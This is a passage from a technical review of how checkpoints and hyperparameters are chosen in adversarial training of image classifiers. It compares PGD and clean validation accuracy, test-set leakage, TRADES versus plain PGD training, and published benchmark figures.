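The test images had no part in choosing $v$, so $T_v$ equals $A_v$ on average. The highest $T_j$ does depend on them, and it will on average be at least as high as the highest $A_j$, because the winner may owe part of its lead to luck. Averaging over possible test sets gives

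$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j T_j - T_v\right] \ge \max_j A_j - A_v$$

The right-hand side is the regret that matters for new images. If two checkpoints disagree on 10% of the 10,000 test images, the difference between their test scores has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a measured difference of 0.2 points could be due to chance.

However, the experiment used only one architecture, one dataset and one threat model, and it produced a single regret figure, which is not enough to estimate how much regret varies between runs.

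It also used the same kind of attack to choose the checkpoint and to evaluate it. If PGD overrates a checkpoint on the validation images, it will probably overrate it on the test images too, and the regret will still look small. The 0.2-point regret shows that 1,000 images can stand in for the test set under PGD, but not that the selected checkpoint would also do well under AutoAttack. Pan has found collapsed single-step networks that PGD validation failed to reject.

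This matters less when the checkpoints' PGD accuracies are far apart. In the Wide ResNet run, PGD accuracy was 8.2 points lower at the last checkpoints than at the best one. For their true robust accuracy to be equal, PGD would have to overstate the best checkpoint's accuracy by 8.2 points more than it overstated theirs. That would be a very large change within one run of ordinary PGD training. The change of attack rule that Pang and colleagues tested widened the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy by only about two points. PGD validation accuracy is therefore fairly safe for avoiding late, overfitted checkpoints, but much less reliable for choosing between two neighbouring checkpoints whose scores differ by half a point.

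### Choosing on the test set

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates the reported accuracy, because the same images are used to select the checkpoint and to evaluate it. For CIFAR-10, the inflation is probably small. Under the same assumptions that gave an inflation of 1.8 points for the best of a hundred equally good checkpoints on 1,000 validation images, the inflation on 10,000 test images is only about 0.6 points. Rice and colleagues also found a small difference in their experiment, and concluded from it that picking the best checkpoint did not seem to overfit the test set much.

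Comparing one method's best checkpoint with a competing method's last creates a much larger bias. On CIFAR-10, this could favor the first method by eight points of robust accuracy, which is more than the gain reported for most new training methods.

According to Rice and colleagues, the best published result for TRADES relied on an earlier checkpoint that did well on the test set. The TRADES paper describes a 100-epoch schedule with the first learning rate cut at epoch 75, but the published code stops after 76 epochs. When Rice and colleagues ran the full 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after the first cut had the best test performance. If test results guided the choice of a fixed stopping epoch, that choice leaks the same information as picking the checkpoint directly.

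Rice and colleagues also chose many of their own checkpoints on the test set. All the lowest errors in the table above come from checkpoints chosen this way, as does the 42.3% they report for plain PGD training in their comparison with TRADES, but not the 46.9% from the validation experiment. They urge other researchers to use validation sets, and Gowal and colleagues did so later the same year.

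### Comparing TRADES and plain PGD training under one stopping rule

Zhang and colleagues reported a robust test error of 43.4% for TRADES under PGD-20. Mądry and colleagues' earlier network had an error of 54.2% under PGD-20, so TRADES seemed almost 11 points better, although the networks and the exact attacks differed.

Rice and colleagues found that TRADES lost its reported advantage over plain PGD training when they kept the best checkpoint for both methods. They first trained TRADES to the end with its public code to check whether it overfits. Its error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training. They then trained the same kind of Wide ResNet with plain PGD training and kept the checkpoint with the best test performance. Under the PGD-20 attack from the TRADES paper, this checkpoint had an error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the published figure for TRADES. Their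 own version of PGD was a little stronger and raised both errors, but plain PGD training still had the lower error.

Gowal and colleagues disputed this conclusion. They trained new Wide ResNets with both methods, selected every checkpoint by PGD-40 validation accuracy, and tested the selected networks with a stronger set of attacks drawn partly from AutoAttack. TRADES reached 51.91% accuracy and plain PGD training 50.80%. Accuracy across ten repetitions of plain PGD training had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so the 1.1-point lead for TRADES is unlikely to be chance.

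| Attack and networks | TRADES error | Plain PGD training error |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, published TRADES result | 43.4% | 42.3% |
| PGD-20, TRADES retrained | 44.1% | 42.3% |
| Slightly stronger PGD, TRADES retrained | 45.0% | 43.2% |
| PGD-40 with margin loss, new networks | 46.2% | 46.1% |
| Stronger set of attacks, same new networks | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The last two rows, from Gowal and colleagues, help explain the disagreement. Both use checkpoints selected on validation images. Plain PGD training and TRADES are practically tied under PGD-40, but the stronger attacks add 3.1 points to the error of plain PGD training and only 1.9 points to that of TRADES. Early stopping does explain most of TRADES's original lead, as Rice and colleagues argued, but they compared the methods using PGD, which does not measure the remaining difference.

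Even that difference may come partly from tuning. When Gowal and colleagues trained with perturbations of up to 9.6/255 instead of 8/255, the accuracy of plain PGD training under the strong attacks rose to 51.81%, almost level with TRADES.

### Extra data and weight averaging

Rice and colleagues tried semi-supervised training, adding 500,000 images from outside CIFAR-10 that an ordinary classifier had labeled. Late in the run, robust test error fluctuated instead of climbing steadily as it had without the extra images, even after the error on the training images had settled. It averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 40.2% at the best checkpoint.

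With 10,000 test images, one score has a standard error of only 0.5 points, so swings of this size reflect real changes in the network. They also make the choice of checkpoint matter a lot. An average late checkpoint was no better than the early-stopped network trained without the extra images, which had an error of 46.9%, but the best checkpoint was almost seven points better.

Rice and colleagues picked the 40.2% checkpoint using the test set, so their result does not show which checkpoint they would have picked with a validation set. The differences between checkpoints are large enough to detect with a small validation set, though. Even if two of these checkpoints disagreed on 20% of images, the difference between their scores on 1,000 images would have a standard error of 1.4 points, which is small enough to tell a good epoch from one that is five points worse.

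Results from Gowal and colleagues suggest that selecting checkpoints by validation accuracy can work with extra data. They used the same 500,000 images, selected checkpoints by PGD-40 validation accuracy, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. Robust test accuracy averaged 58.41%, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. If their late checkpoints were as erratic as those of Rice and colleagues, the selection must have reliably avoided the bad ones. However, their batches were eight times as large, which may have made training steadier.

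Weight averaging makes a slightly wrong choice of checkpoint less harmful. The ordinary weights may be at their best for only a short time after a cut in the learning rate, so a noisy validation score can easily lead to choosing a checkpoint outside that period. This is much less likely with averaged weights, for which Gowal and colleagues found a 25-epoch plateau.

Averaging gained 0.73 points with extra data and 1.41 points without it. It also brought the network to about 50% accuracy under PGD-40 early in training, long before the ordinary weights peaked. A plateau of 25 epochs is short in a 200-epoch run, so averaging makes the exact stopping point less important but doesn't make the last checkpoint a safe choice. Extra data is not always needed to reduce robust overfitting. Zhu and Rao cite a 2021 finding by Rebuffi and colleagues that data augmentation, which trains on altered copies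 of the existing images, can reduce it when combined with weight averaging.

### Recent practice and the 2026 AutoAttack figures

Researchers still select checkpoints in much the same way. In 2025, Brooks and colleagues trained a VGG-16 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. They attacked 1,024 validation images with PGD-20 and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on them, explicitly to limit robust overfitting. The 2026 benchmark by Pan and Yao uses the same selection rule for every method, which rules out the kind of unequal comparison that had favoured TRADES.

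Their CIFAR-10 results include PGD training without and with weight averaging. Each figure is the mean of three ResNet-18 runs:

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.35% | 48.35% | 44.33% |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 82.36% | 55.05% | 50.49% |

According to the benchmark's protocol, both the upper and lower rows use the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 validation accuracy. The 6.2-point difference between them under AutoAttack therefore does not measure the benefit of early stopping over training to the end.

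The difference may not measure the effect of averaging alone either. Pan and Yao say they applied both weight averaging and label smoothing, which trains the network to give less confident answers, to all methods. Judging by its name, the plain method leaves out averaging, which contradicts that statement, and it is unclear whether it also leaves out label smoothing. The difference is also more than four times the 1.41 points that Gowal and colleagues measured for averaging, although they used a larger network and a different schedule.

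The plain network's PGD-10 accuracy of 48.35% is surprisingly low for a selected checkpoint. The ResNet-18 variant that Rice and colleagues selected using 1,000 held-out images had a PGD accuracy of 53.1%, almost five points higher. Either an overfitted late checkpoint or a less suitable training recipe could explain the low figure. Pan and Yao trained for 100 epochs with a learning rate that rises and then falls. In the earlier experiments, this type of schedule had a worse best checkpoint than one with sudden cuts. Pan and Yao's tables list only the selected checkpoints, so readers can't tell from them which explanation is right.

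The averaged version also did better on harder datasets. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 26.90% on CIFAR-100, compared with 21.44% for plain PGD training, and 19.77% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 17.04%. Pan's later paper repeats the benchmark's figures for all three datasets without retraining the networks, so it does not independently confirm them. Separating the effect of averaging from that of checkpoint selection would require training with and without averaging under otherwise identical settings, then running AutoAttack on both the selected and the last checkpoint of each run.

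## What clean validation accuracy would choose instead

In ordinary training, people often keep the checkpoint with the highest clean validation accuracy, and they could apply the same rule to adversarial training. Write $C(f)$ for a network's clean accuracy and $B(f)$ for the boundary error from Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the share of images that the network mislabels only under attack. Robust accuracy is the difference between them:

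$$R(f) = C(f) - B(f)$$

Clean accuracy measures only the first term. A network $f_1$ with higher clean accuracy than $f_2$ is still the less robust of the two whenever

$$B(f_1) - B(f_2) > C(f_1) - C(f_2)$$

The comparisons below use PGD accuracy in place of $R$ unless they name another attack. This understates a network's boundary error when PGD misses perturbations that would cause a misclassification.

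### The best and last checkpoints of a run

The appendix of Rice and colleagues gives clean and robust test error for 12 training runs, both at the checkpoint with the lowest robust error and averaged over the last five epochs. They did not use these figures to compare selection criteria, but the regret of selecting by clean accuracy can be calculated from them if the trainer has only those two candidates. The table lists accuracies instead of errors, and the change in percentage points from the most robust checkpoint to the end of the run.

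| Dataset and training method | Limit | Change in clean accuracy | Change in PGD accuracy | Regret of clean selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD | ℓ∞ | +0.2 | −6.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN, PGD | ℓ2 | +0.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | ℓ∞ | +0.5 | −8.2 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | ℓ2 | +0.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | ℓ∞ | +1.2 | −6.1 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | ℓ2 | +0.6 | −2.4 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | ℓ∞ | +0.9 | −5.6 | 5.6 |
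| CIFAR-10, TRADES | ℓ2 | −18.2 | −4.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | ℓ∞ | +1.4 | −6.7 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | ℓ2 | −2.4 | −5.7 | 0 |
| ImageNet, PGD | ℓ∞ | −13.5 | −22.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet, PGD | ℓ2 | −23.1 | −31.8 | 0 |

Selecting by clean accuracy would choose the late checkpoint in eight runs and the robust one in four. Its average regret is 3.3 points, against 8.7 for always keeping a late checkpoint. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the two ImageNet runs, where the network lost clean accuracy and robustness together. PGD accuracy has zero regret in this table because it defined the best checkpoint. The fair figure for comparison is PGD's regret of 0.2 points in the experiment with 1,000 held-out images.

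In practice, someone training a model would choose among all the saved checkpoints, and the one with the highest clean accuracy could be neither of these two, so the actual regret could be smaller or larger. Three of the eight gains in clean accuracy are 0.3 points or less and could be due to chance.

In the CIFAR-10 run with PGD training and an ℓ∞ limit, clean error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% between the early and late checkpoints, while boundary error rose from 29.3% to 38.0%, so PGD accuracy fell by 8.2 points. A validation set of 1,000 images would often fail to show the small clean improvement. If the two checkpoints disagree on 8% of clean images, the difference between their clean scores has a standard error of 0.9 points, and the late checkpoint scores higher about seven times in ten. Selecting by clean accuracy would therefore lose an average of 5.8 points of PGD accuracy compared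 with always choosing the early checkpoint. Selecting by PGD accuracy would almost never choose the late checkpoint, because the 8.2-point difference is about six standard errors even if the checkpoints disagree on 20% of attacked images.

Clean accuracy is a better criterion in some other runs. Rice and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 variant in five runs, each with a different addition meant to reduce overfitting: two penalties on large weights, two kinds of data augmentation, and extra images labelled by another network. In every run, the most robust checkpoint had a clean error 0.4 to 5.8 points lower than the late checkpoints, so choosing between the two by clean accuracy would have given the more robust one. Whether clean accuracy rises or falls during robust overfitting depends on the training recipe, and the trainer can't know which will happen without measuring robustness.

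### Choosing between settings

Among the best checkpoints of those same five runs, the one with the lowest clean error (14.9%) came from tuned weight decay and had a robust error of 46.4%. The checkpoint from the run with extra images had a clean error of 17.2% and a robust error of 40.2%. Selecting by clean accuracy would therefore choose weight decay, with a regret of 6.2 points in robust error.

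The weight β in TRADES is a harder case for clean accuracy, since its purpose is to trade one term against the other. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Attack | β = 1 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.64% | 84.92% |
| PGD-20 | 49.14% | 56.61% |
| PGD-1000 | 48.90% | 56.43% |
| DeepFool | 59.10% | 61.38% |
| L-BFGS | 84.41% | 81.58% |
| C&W | 84.03% | 81.24% |

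Raising β from 1 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 3.7 points and boundary error by 11.2 points. Selecting by clean accuracy gives β = 1, with a regret of 7.5 points whether the attack takes 20 steps or 1,000.

The last two attacks rank the networks in the same order as clean accuracy. These attacks were weak as Zhang and colleagues ran them. L-BFGS left the β = 1 network with 84.41% accuracy, while PGD-1000 reduced it to 48.90%. An attack that fails on nearly every image measures little more than clean accuracy, so a trainer who validates with a badly configured attack can select by clean accuracy without knowing it.

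Clean accuracy does even worse over a wider range of β. In Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiment, clean accuracy and PGD-20 accuracy rank all ten tested values, from 0.1 to 5, in opposite orders. Selecting by clean accuracy gives β = 0.1, the least robust candidate, with a regret of 24.1 points. On MNIST, clean accuracy varied only between 99.16% and 99.41% over the same range, but selecting by it would still give β = 0.1 and a PGD accuracy of 91.09% instead of 95.65%.

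Clean accuracy tends to select no adversarial training at all when that is one of the candidates. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary network trained on SVHN reached 99.3% clean accuracy and 0.4% under PGD. As the training perturbation limit or the share of attacked images in each batch increased, clean accuracy tended to fall. PGD accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply at the strongest settings, where the network was too small to fit the attacked images.

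### Clean accuracy during a collapse

Selecting by clean accuracy is most harmful when single-step training collapses. Pan retrained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%. A trainer who compared the two by clean accuracy would keep the later, collapsed one.

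Clean accuracy is also a poor criterion for choosing between repeated runs. Pan trained four networks with another single-step method, changing only the random seed. Two remained robust, with clean accuracies of 79.3% and 79.8% and an average AutoAttack accuracy of 50.67%. The other two collapsed, with clean accuracies of 92.6% and 92.4% and AutoAttack accuracies of about 7.5%. Selecting by clean accuracy would choose a collapsed network, for a regret of about 43 points under AutoAttack.

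Pan also tried to detect trouble from the network's outputs, without a separate robustness test. Every eight training steps, the method updated the weights $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta_a \max(0, \Delta - \kappa)\,(w - \bar{w})$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the running average of the weights, $\eta_a$ sets the strength of the pull and $\kappa$ is a threshold. $\Delta$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. It compares the averaged network's predictions with the current network's predictions on attacked images, and Pan describes it as a comparison of clean and adversarial outputs. While $\Delta$ stays below the threshold, nothing happens.

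In four of five runs, the final AutoAttack accuracy was between 50.1% and 50.5%. In the fifth, robustness declined slowly, $\Delta$ never crossed the threshold, and the network ended at 7.14%. Pan reports that a reset triggered by a drop in PGD-10 validation accuracy rescued the same seed. (The failure is fourth in Pan's list of results and the run with resets is third, so readers can't easily check the pairing.)

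Pan's explanation is that a trigger based on the clean function, like the clean function itself, does not reveal lost robustness. The choice of attack probably contributed too. The check used only one extra forward pass, which is too few for a new multi-step attack. The attacked images therefore presumably came from the single-step training attack, which a collapsing network still resists. If so, comparing clean and attacked outputs is reasonable, but it needs a stronger attack than the one used in training.

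### Correlation across many models

Across large collections of adversarially trained networks, clean and robust accuracy often rise together. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 6,466 small architectures on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe, using PGD-7 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and three seeds per architecture. The Spearman rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.985. Clean accuracy after ordinary training predicted PGD accuracy after adversarial training almost as well (0.970), so a trainer could discard poor architectures before running any attack.

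The two rankings differed more among the best architectures, which are the ones that matter for selection. Wu and colleagues tested this with three search methods, each of which could look up the scores of 150 architectures. They guided the searches by clean accuracy or by PGD accuracy at 8/255 and averaged the results over 100 repetitions:

| Search method | Guide | PGD accuracy at 8/255 | PGD accuracy at 3/255 |
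|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | Clean | 47.8% | 69.2% |
| Local search | PGD | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Regularized evolution | Clean | 47.6% | 68.8% |
| Regularized evolution | PGD | 47.8% | 68.6% |
| Random search | Clean | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Random search | PGD | 47.1% | 67.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that searching by robust accuracy finds more robust architectures. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, these searches beat the clean-guided ones by 0.1 to 0.3 points, but at 3/255 the clean-guided searches did slightly better. With a smaller limit, the attacker can cause errors on fewer images, so robust accuracy is closer to clean accuracy. The two criteria are nearly interchangeable for choosing an architecture from this set, and using the same limit in validation as in the final test matters about as much as the choice of criterion.

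Published defences show a similar pattern. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by AutoAttack accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the ten most robust models have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98 models. The top ten for CIFAR-100 (74.87% against 66.61%) and for ImageNet (77.94% against 73.12%) also have above-average clean accuracy. These models differ in size, training data and year of publication, and a larger network or more data can improve both clean and robust accuracy.

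None of this contradicts the results for TRADES. Suppose that, across some set of candidates, boundary error rises on average by $s$ points for each additional point of clean accuracy. Since robust accuracy is clean accuracy minus boundary error, it changes by

$$1 - s$$

points. The correlation is positive if $s$ is below 1 and negative if $s$ is above 1. Among Wu and colleagues' architectures, the main difference is how well each network can learn the task at all. A weak architecture misclassifies many images with or without an attack, and a better one gains more in clean accuracy than it adds in boundary error.

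Within one run or one sweep of β, the architecture and training images stay the same, so the remaining variation is mostly a trade-off between the two terms. From β = 5 to β = 0.1, clean accuracy rises by 9.6 points and boundary error by 33.7, which makes $s$ about 3.5. Between the two checkpoints on either side of Pan's collapse, $s$ is about 5.7. Pooling many such sweeps from very different architectures could still produce a strong positive correlation, even if the correlation were negative within every sweep.

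Even with a high correlation, clean accuracy can also misrank candidates whose PGD accuracies are close together. If we treat 0.985 as an ordinary linear correlation, the standard deviation that clean accuracy leaves unexplained is $\sqrt{1 - 0.985^2}$, or about 17%, of the standard deviation of PGD accuracy. If PGD accuracy had a standard deviation of five points across the architectures, the unexplained part would be about 0.9 points. This is negligible when rejecting a bad architecture, but it is larger than the differences between many neighbouring checkpoints.

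### Clean accuracy as a warning sign

Clean accuracy has three advantages as a measurement. It involves no attack, so gradient masking cannot inflate it, and its only error comes from the sample of images. It is also an upper limit on robust accuracy, so a network with 60% clean accuracy cannot have 65% robust accuracy, whatever its PGD accuracy. Finally, it takes only one forward pass per image. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so PGD-10 takes roughly thirty times as much compute as measuring clean accuracy.

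Recording both clean and PGD accuracy can expose a failure that is not visible from PGD accuracy alone. One of Pan's two collapsed networks still had 59.2% PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images at the end of training, higher than the roughly 55% that healthy networks scored on the test set. Selecting by PGD-10 could also have picked this network, although its test accuracy under PGD-50 was only 25.6%. Pan concludes that no known validation statistic can detect this kind of collapse, but the network's clean test accuracy was 92.6%, about 13 points higher than that of the healthy runs. Pan does not report its clean accuracy on the validation images, but it was probably just as high, since Pan's explanation is that the network had memorized the validation distribution.

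Bunzel's figures suggest that a clean accuracy of 92.6% should raise suspicion. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reaches 93.02% on CIFAR-10, so the collapsed network, also a ResNet-18, was less than half a point below it. Bunzel could match 41 of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 to ordinary networks with exactly the same architecture. The leaderboard models' clean accuracy was lower by 7.9 points on average, and the smallest gap was 2.2 points. An adversarially trained network that is nearly as accurate as its ordinary counterpart is worth testing with a stronger attack before keeping it.

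A jump in clean accuracy does not prove collapse, however. When Pan replaced drifting weights with their running average, robustness recovered and clean accuracy rose by 6 points, almost as much as the 7 points it rose during the collapse. A scheduled cut in the learning rate can also improve both scores. Better signs of collapse are a sudden rise in clean accuracy without a matching rise in PGD accuracy, or clean accuracy far above that of other runs with the same settings.

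Clean accuracy can also fall during catastrophic overfitting. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that it collapsed on the training images just as robust accuracy on those images suddenly increased. An alarm based on clean accuracy should therefore respond to sudden changes in either direction. It will still miss ordinary robust overfitting, which is gradual.

### Clean accuracy as a second objective

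Users who mostly encounter unperturbed images also have a direct interest in clean accuracy. A trainer can combine the two accuracies in a weighted score, or set a minimum for one and maximize the other. Duesterwald and colleagues took the second approach. If $C_0$ is the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network and $b$ is the loss that the user will accept, they select the candidate with the highest PGD accuracy among those that satisfy

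$$C(f) > C_0 - b$$

This rule was applied to SVHN in a search over the training perturbation limit and the share of attacked images in each batch. With no minimum clean accuracy, a grid search over 50 combinations found a network with 40.0% PGD accuracy and 70.9% clean accuracy. When clean accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 14 points, the search found a network with 38.3% PGD accuracy and 85.6% clean accuracy. The second network's PGD accuracy is 1.7 points lower and its clean accuracy 14.7 points higher, which many would consider a good exchange.

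The minimum clean accuracy has to come from the application. If it is too strict, no adversarially trained candidate may qualify. Duesterwald and colleagues found that random search sometimes returned no candidates under their tightest limits. A looser minimum leaves several candidates, and the trainer still needs PGD accuracy to choose among them.

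## Choosing hyperparameters by PGD validation accuracy

A sweep trains a network with each of many combinations of settings. It uses PGD validation accuracy twice, first to find the best checkpoint of each run and then to compare the runs.

1. Choose the validation images, the evaluation attack and its perturbation limit, and keep them the same for every configuration, whatever attack that configuration uses in training.
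2. Decide how much clean accuracy counts, as a weight or as a minimum, before seeing any scores.
3. Train each configuration for its full schedule, including the cuts in the learning rate, and run the evaluation attack after every epoch.
4. Score each configuration by its best checkpoint.
5. Retrain the few leading configurations with new random seeds and compare their average scores, leaving out the runs that put them on the shortlist.
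6. Test the winner once on the test set with a stronger attack.

The fifth step matters because chance has usually inflated the original score of the top configuration in a long list. If the robust accuracy of repeated runs has a standard deviation of 0.23 points, as in Gowal and colleagues' baseline, variation between seeds alone gives the difference between two configurations' mean accuracies a standard error of $0.23\sqrt{2/k}$ points, where $k$ is the number of runs of each. That is 0.33 points with one run and 0.19 with three. More seeds do little to reduce the sampling error from a small validation set, so separating two close configurations may also require more validation images.

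### The training limit and the evaluation limit

The perturbation limit in training is a setting worth tuning, but only if the evaluation limit stays fixed. Let $R_\epsilon(f)$ be the robust accuracy of a network $f$ at limit $\epsilon$. A smaller limit leaves the attacker fewer perturbations to choose from, so

$$R_{\epsilon_1}(f) \ge R_{\epsilon_2}(f) \quad \text{whenever } \epsilon_1 < \epsilon_2$$

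and at a limit of zero, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. If the evaluation limit follows the training limit, lowering both can raise the score even as the network becomes less robust. A sweep that included a limit of zero would select ordinary training, because an undefended ResNet-18 would score about 93% on CIFAR-10 and a good adversarially trained one only about 53%.

Durgule's two Fashion-MNIST networks are a smaller example of the same error. The network trained at a limit of 0.1 has 72.98% accuracy when tested at 0.1, and the one trained at 0.2 has 68.24% when tested at 0.2. Choosing by these figures would favor the first network, although the second is more accurate when both are tested at the same limit, whether 0.1 or 0.2.

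Duesterwald and colleagues kept the evaluation limit fixed, at 0.03 for SVHN and 0.3 for MNIST, while they varied the training limit and the share of attacked images in each batch. The most robust configurations they found had training limits of 0.049 and 0.49, about 1.6 times the evaluation limit. When they required a minimum clean accuracy, the best training limits dropped to 0.032 for SVHN, which is still above the evaluation limit, and 0.22 for MNIST, which is below it. The best training limit can therefore be above or below the evaluation limit, and setting the two equal may miss it. Gowal and colleagues also saw a gain from training at 9.6/255 and testing at 8/255.

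### Fixing the weight on clean accuracy

A trainer who cares about both kinds of accuracy can score a configuration by

$$S = wC + (1 - w)A$$

where $C$ is clean accuracy, $A$ is PGD accuracy and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, set $w$ to 0.5 in their search experiments.

A comparison by Pang and colleagues shows why the weight has to be chosen first. Batch-normalization layers can be in training or evaluation mode while PGD generates the training examples, and published methods differ on this. Across six architectures on CIFAR-10, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points, while PGD-10 accuracy changed by −0.56 to +0.06 points and AutoAttack accuracy by −0.34 to +0.24 points.

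The PGD loss was largest for a Wide ResNet called WRN-34-10, where clean accuracy rose by 1.31 points and PGD-10 accuracy fell by 0.56. Evaluation mode wins there if

$$1.31w > 0.56(1 - w)$$

which means any weight above 0.30. A trainer who counts only PGD accuracy would choose training mode, and one who weights the two equally would choose evaluation mode. Anyone who sets the weight after seeing these numbers can justify either choice.

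The 0.56 points may also be due to chance. Pang and colleagues trained the same architecture with TRADES at limits of 0.031 and 8/255, which differ by only about 1%. With the weight decay they recommend, evaluation mode raised PGD-10 accuracy by 1.20 points at the first limit and by 0.04 at the second. Since the gain from one setting differed by more than a point between two nearly identical experiments, it is risky to judge such a setting from a single run of each configuration.

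### Best checkpoint or last checkpoint

Rice and colleagues tried five additions to PGD training that might reduce robust overfitting, using a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10. Two penalized large weights. The ℓ1 penalty uses their absolute values, and weight decay uses their squares. The third, cutout, hides a patch of each training image, and the fourth, mixup, trains on blends of two images. The fifth added the 500,000 extra images. The table gives robust test error under PGD-10, both averaged over the last five epochs and at the best checkpoint of each run.

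| Addition | Error at the end | Lowest error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra images | 47.1% | 40.2% | 6.9 points |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% | 2.1 points |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% | 2.8 points |
| ℓ1 penalty | 53.0% | 48.6% | 4.4 points |
| Weight decay | 55.2% | 46.4% | 8.8 points |

Weight decay ranks last by final error but third by lowest error, a tenth of a point behind mixup. Final error is the lowest error plus any increase from later overfitting. Excluding the run with extra images, the lowest errors span only 2.3 points and the increases span 6.7, so a ranking by final error mostly reflects how badly each run overfitted. Someone who keeps the best checkpoint avoids that increase and has no reason to penalize a configuration for it.

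How much worse a choice based on final error is depends on which methods are compared. If the only candidates are the two penalties, the ℓ1 penalty has the lower final error, but its best checkpoint is 2.2 points worse than that of weight decay. If the candidates are all the methods except training with the extra images, cutout has the lowest final error, and its best checkpoint is only 0.4 points worse than mixup's. When training with the extra images is included, it ranks first by both final error and best-checkpoint error.

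The weight-decay row of the preprint's main table contains a misprint. It lists the difference as 55.2, which repeats the final error, but the subtraction gives 8.8. An appendix table lists the difference as 8.8 but the final error as 51.4%, which would make the difference 5.0. The text describes weight decay as the best of the explicit penalties, which is true if its final error is 51.4% but not if it is 55.2%. If 51.4% is right, weight decay ranks second to last by final error, ahead of the ℓ1 penalty and one place below its rank by best checkpoint. The preprint also gives two values for the tuned strength of weight decay, 0.05 and 0.005.

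All these errors were measured on test images, which were also used to choose the best checkpoint, so the table shows the two rankings but not what a validation set would have selected. Rice and colleagues also seem to have chosen the strength of most additions by the error at the end of training. They report that choosing by the best checkpoint's error gave the same strength for the ℓ1 penalty. For the others, it might have given a different strength and a lower error.

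Plain PGD training reached 46.7% at its best checkpoint, so plain training, cutout, weight decay and mixup are all within 0.4 points of each other. With two such runs disagreeing on 10% of the 10,000 test images, and with the seed variation above, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.45 points. These small gaps are therefore within noise, and only the ℓ1 penalty and the extra images clearly differ from plain training.

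Rice and colleagues again compared best checkpoints when they tuned the learning rate schedule. They tried 13 schedules, changing one number at a time, and stopped each run after 150 epochs because most of the overfitting came soon after the first cut in the rate. Starting at 0.5 instead of 0.1 raised the best checkpoint's error from 46.7% to 51.0%, and cutting the rate before epoch 100 never helped. Cutting the rate to 0.006 gave the lowest error of all the schedules, 46.0%. If all 13 were equally good, chance alone would put the lowest error about half a point below the average. But a cut to 0.008 gave 46.1%, and the error rose steadily for larger values, which makes a real improvement more likely.

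### Weight decay and batch size

Rice and colleagues' weight-decay values were mostly ten times apart, starting at 0.0005. Pang and colleagues looked at smaller differences, because published methods used 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005 and rarely drew attention to the choice. For WRN-34-10 they measured:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
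| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Clean accuracy barely changes, while PGD-10 accuracy rises by 7.2 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 5.8. PGD overstates the gain by 1.4 points, but the gain is so large that both attacks rank the three values in the same order. The two rankings also match on a network twice as wide. In six comparisons with TRADES, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased AutoAttack accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points, more than the gains reported for many new training methods.

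Smaller weight decay made the network learn faster at first and overfit sooner. A sweep that ended every run after a few epochs could therefore favour a value that does worse over the full schedule. To check whether the early overfitting explained the result, Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before the overfitting began, and a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the most robust network.

Hyperparameters also interact, and a sweep that changes one at a time can miss this. At a learning rate of 0.1, Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 53.58% PGD-10 accuracy with a batch size of 128 and 50.69% with a batch size of 512. When they raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, the larger batch reached 53.36%, so most of the gap came from using a learning rate that suited the smaller batch.

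### Where PGD-10 and AutoAttack prefer different settings

Pang and colleagues report both PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy for most of their settings, so the regret of tuning by PGD-10 can be read off their results. The two attacks prefer different values in several comparisons, for example:

| Setting and network | PGD-10 prefers | AutoAttack prefers | Regret under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, WRN-34-10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.29 points |
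| Optimizer, ResNet-18 | Nesterov momentum | Ordinary momentum | 0.29 points |
| Activation function, WRN-34-10 | ReLU | Softplus | 0.51 points |
| Batch-normalization mode, WRN-34-10 with TRADES | Training mode | Evaluation mode | 0.60 points |

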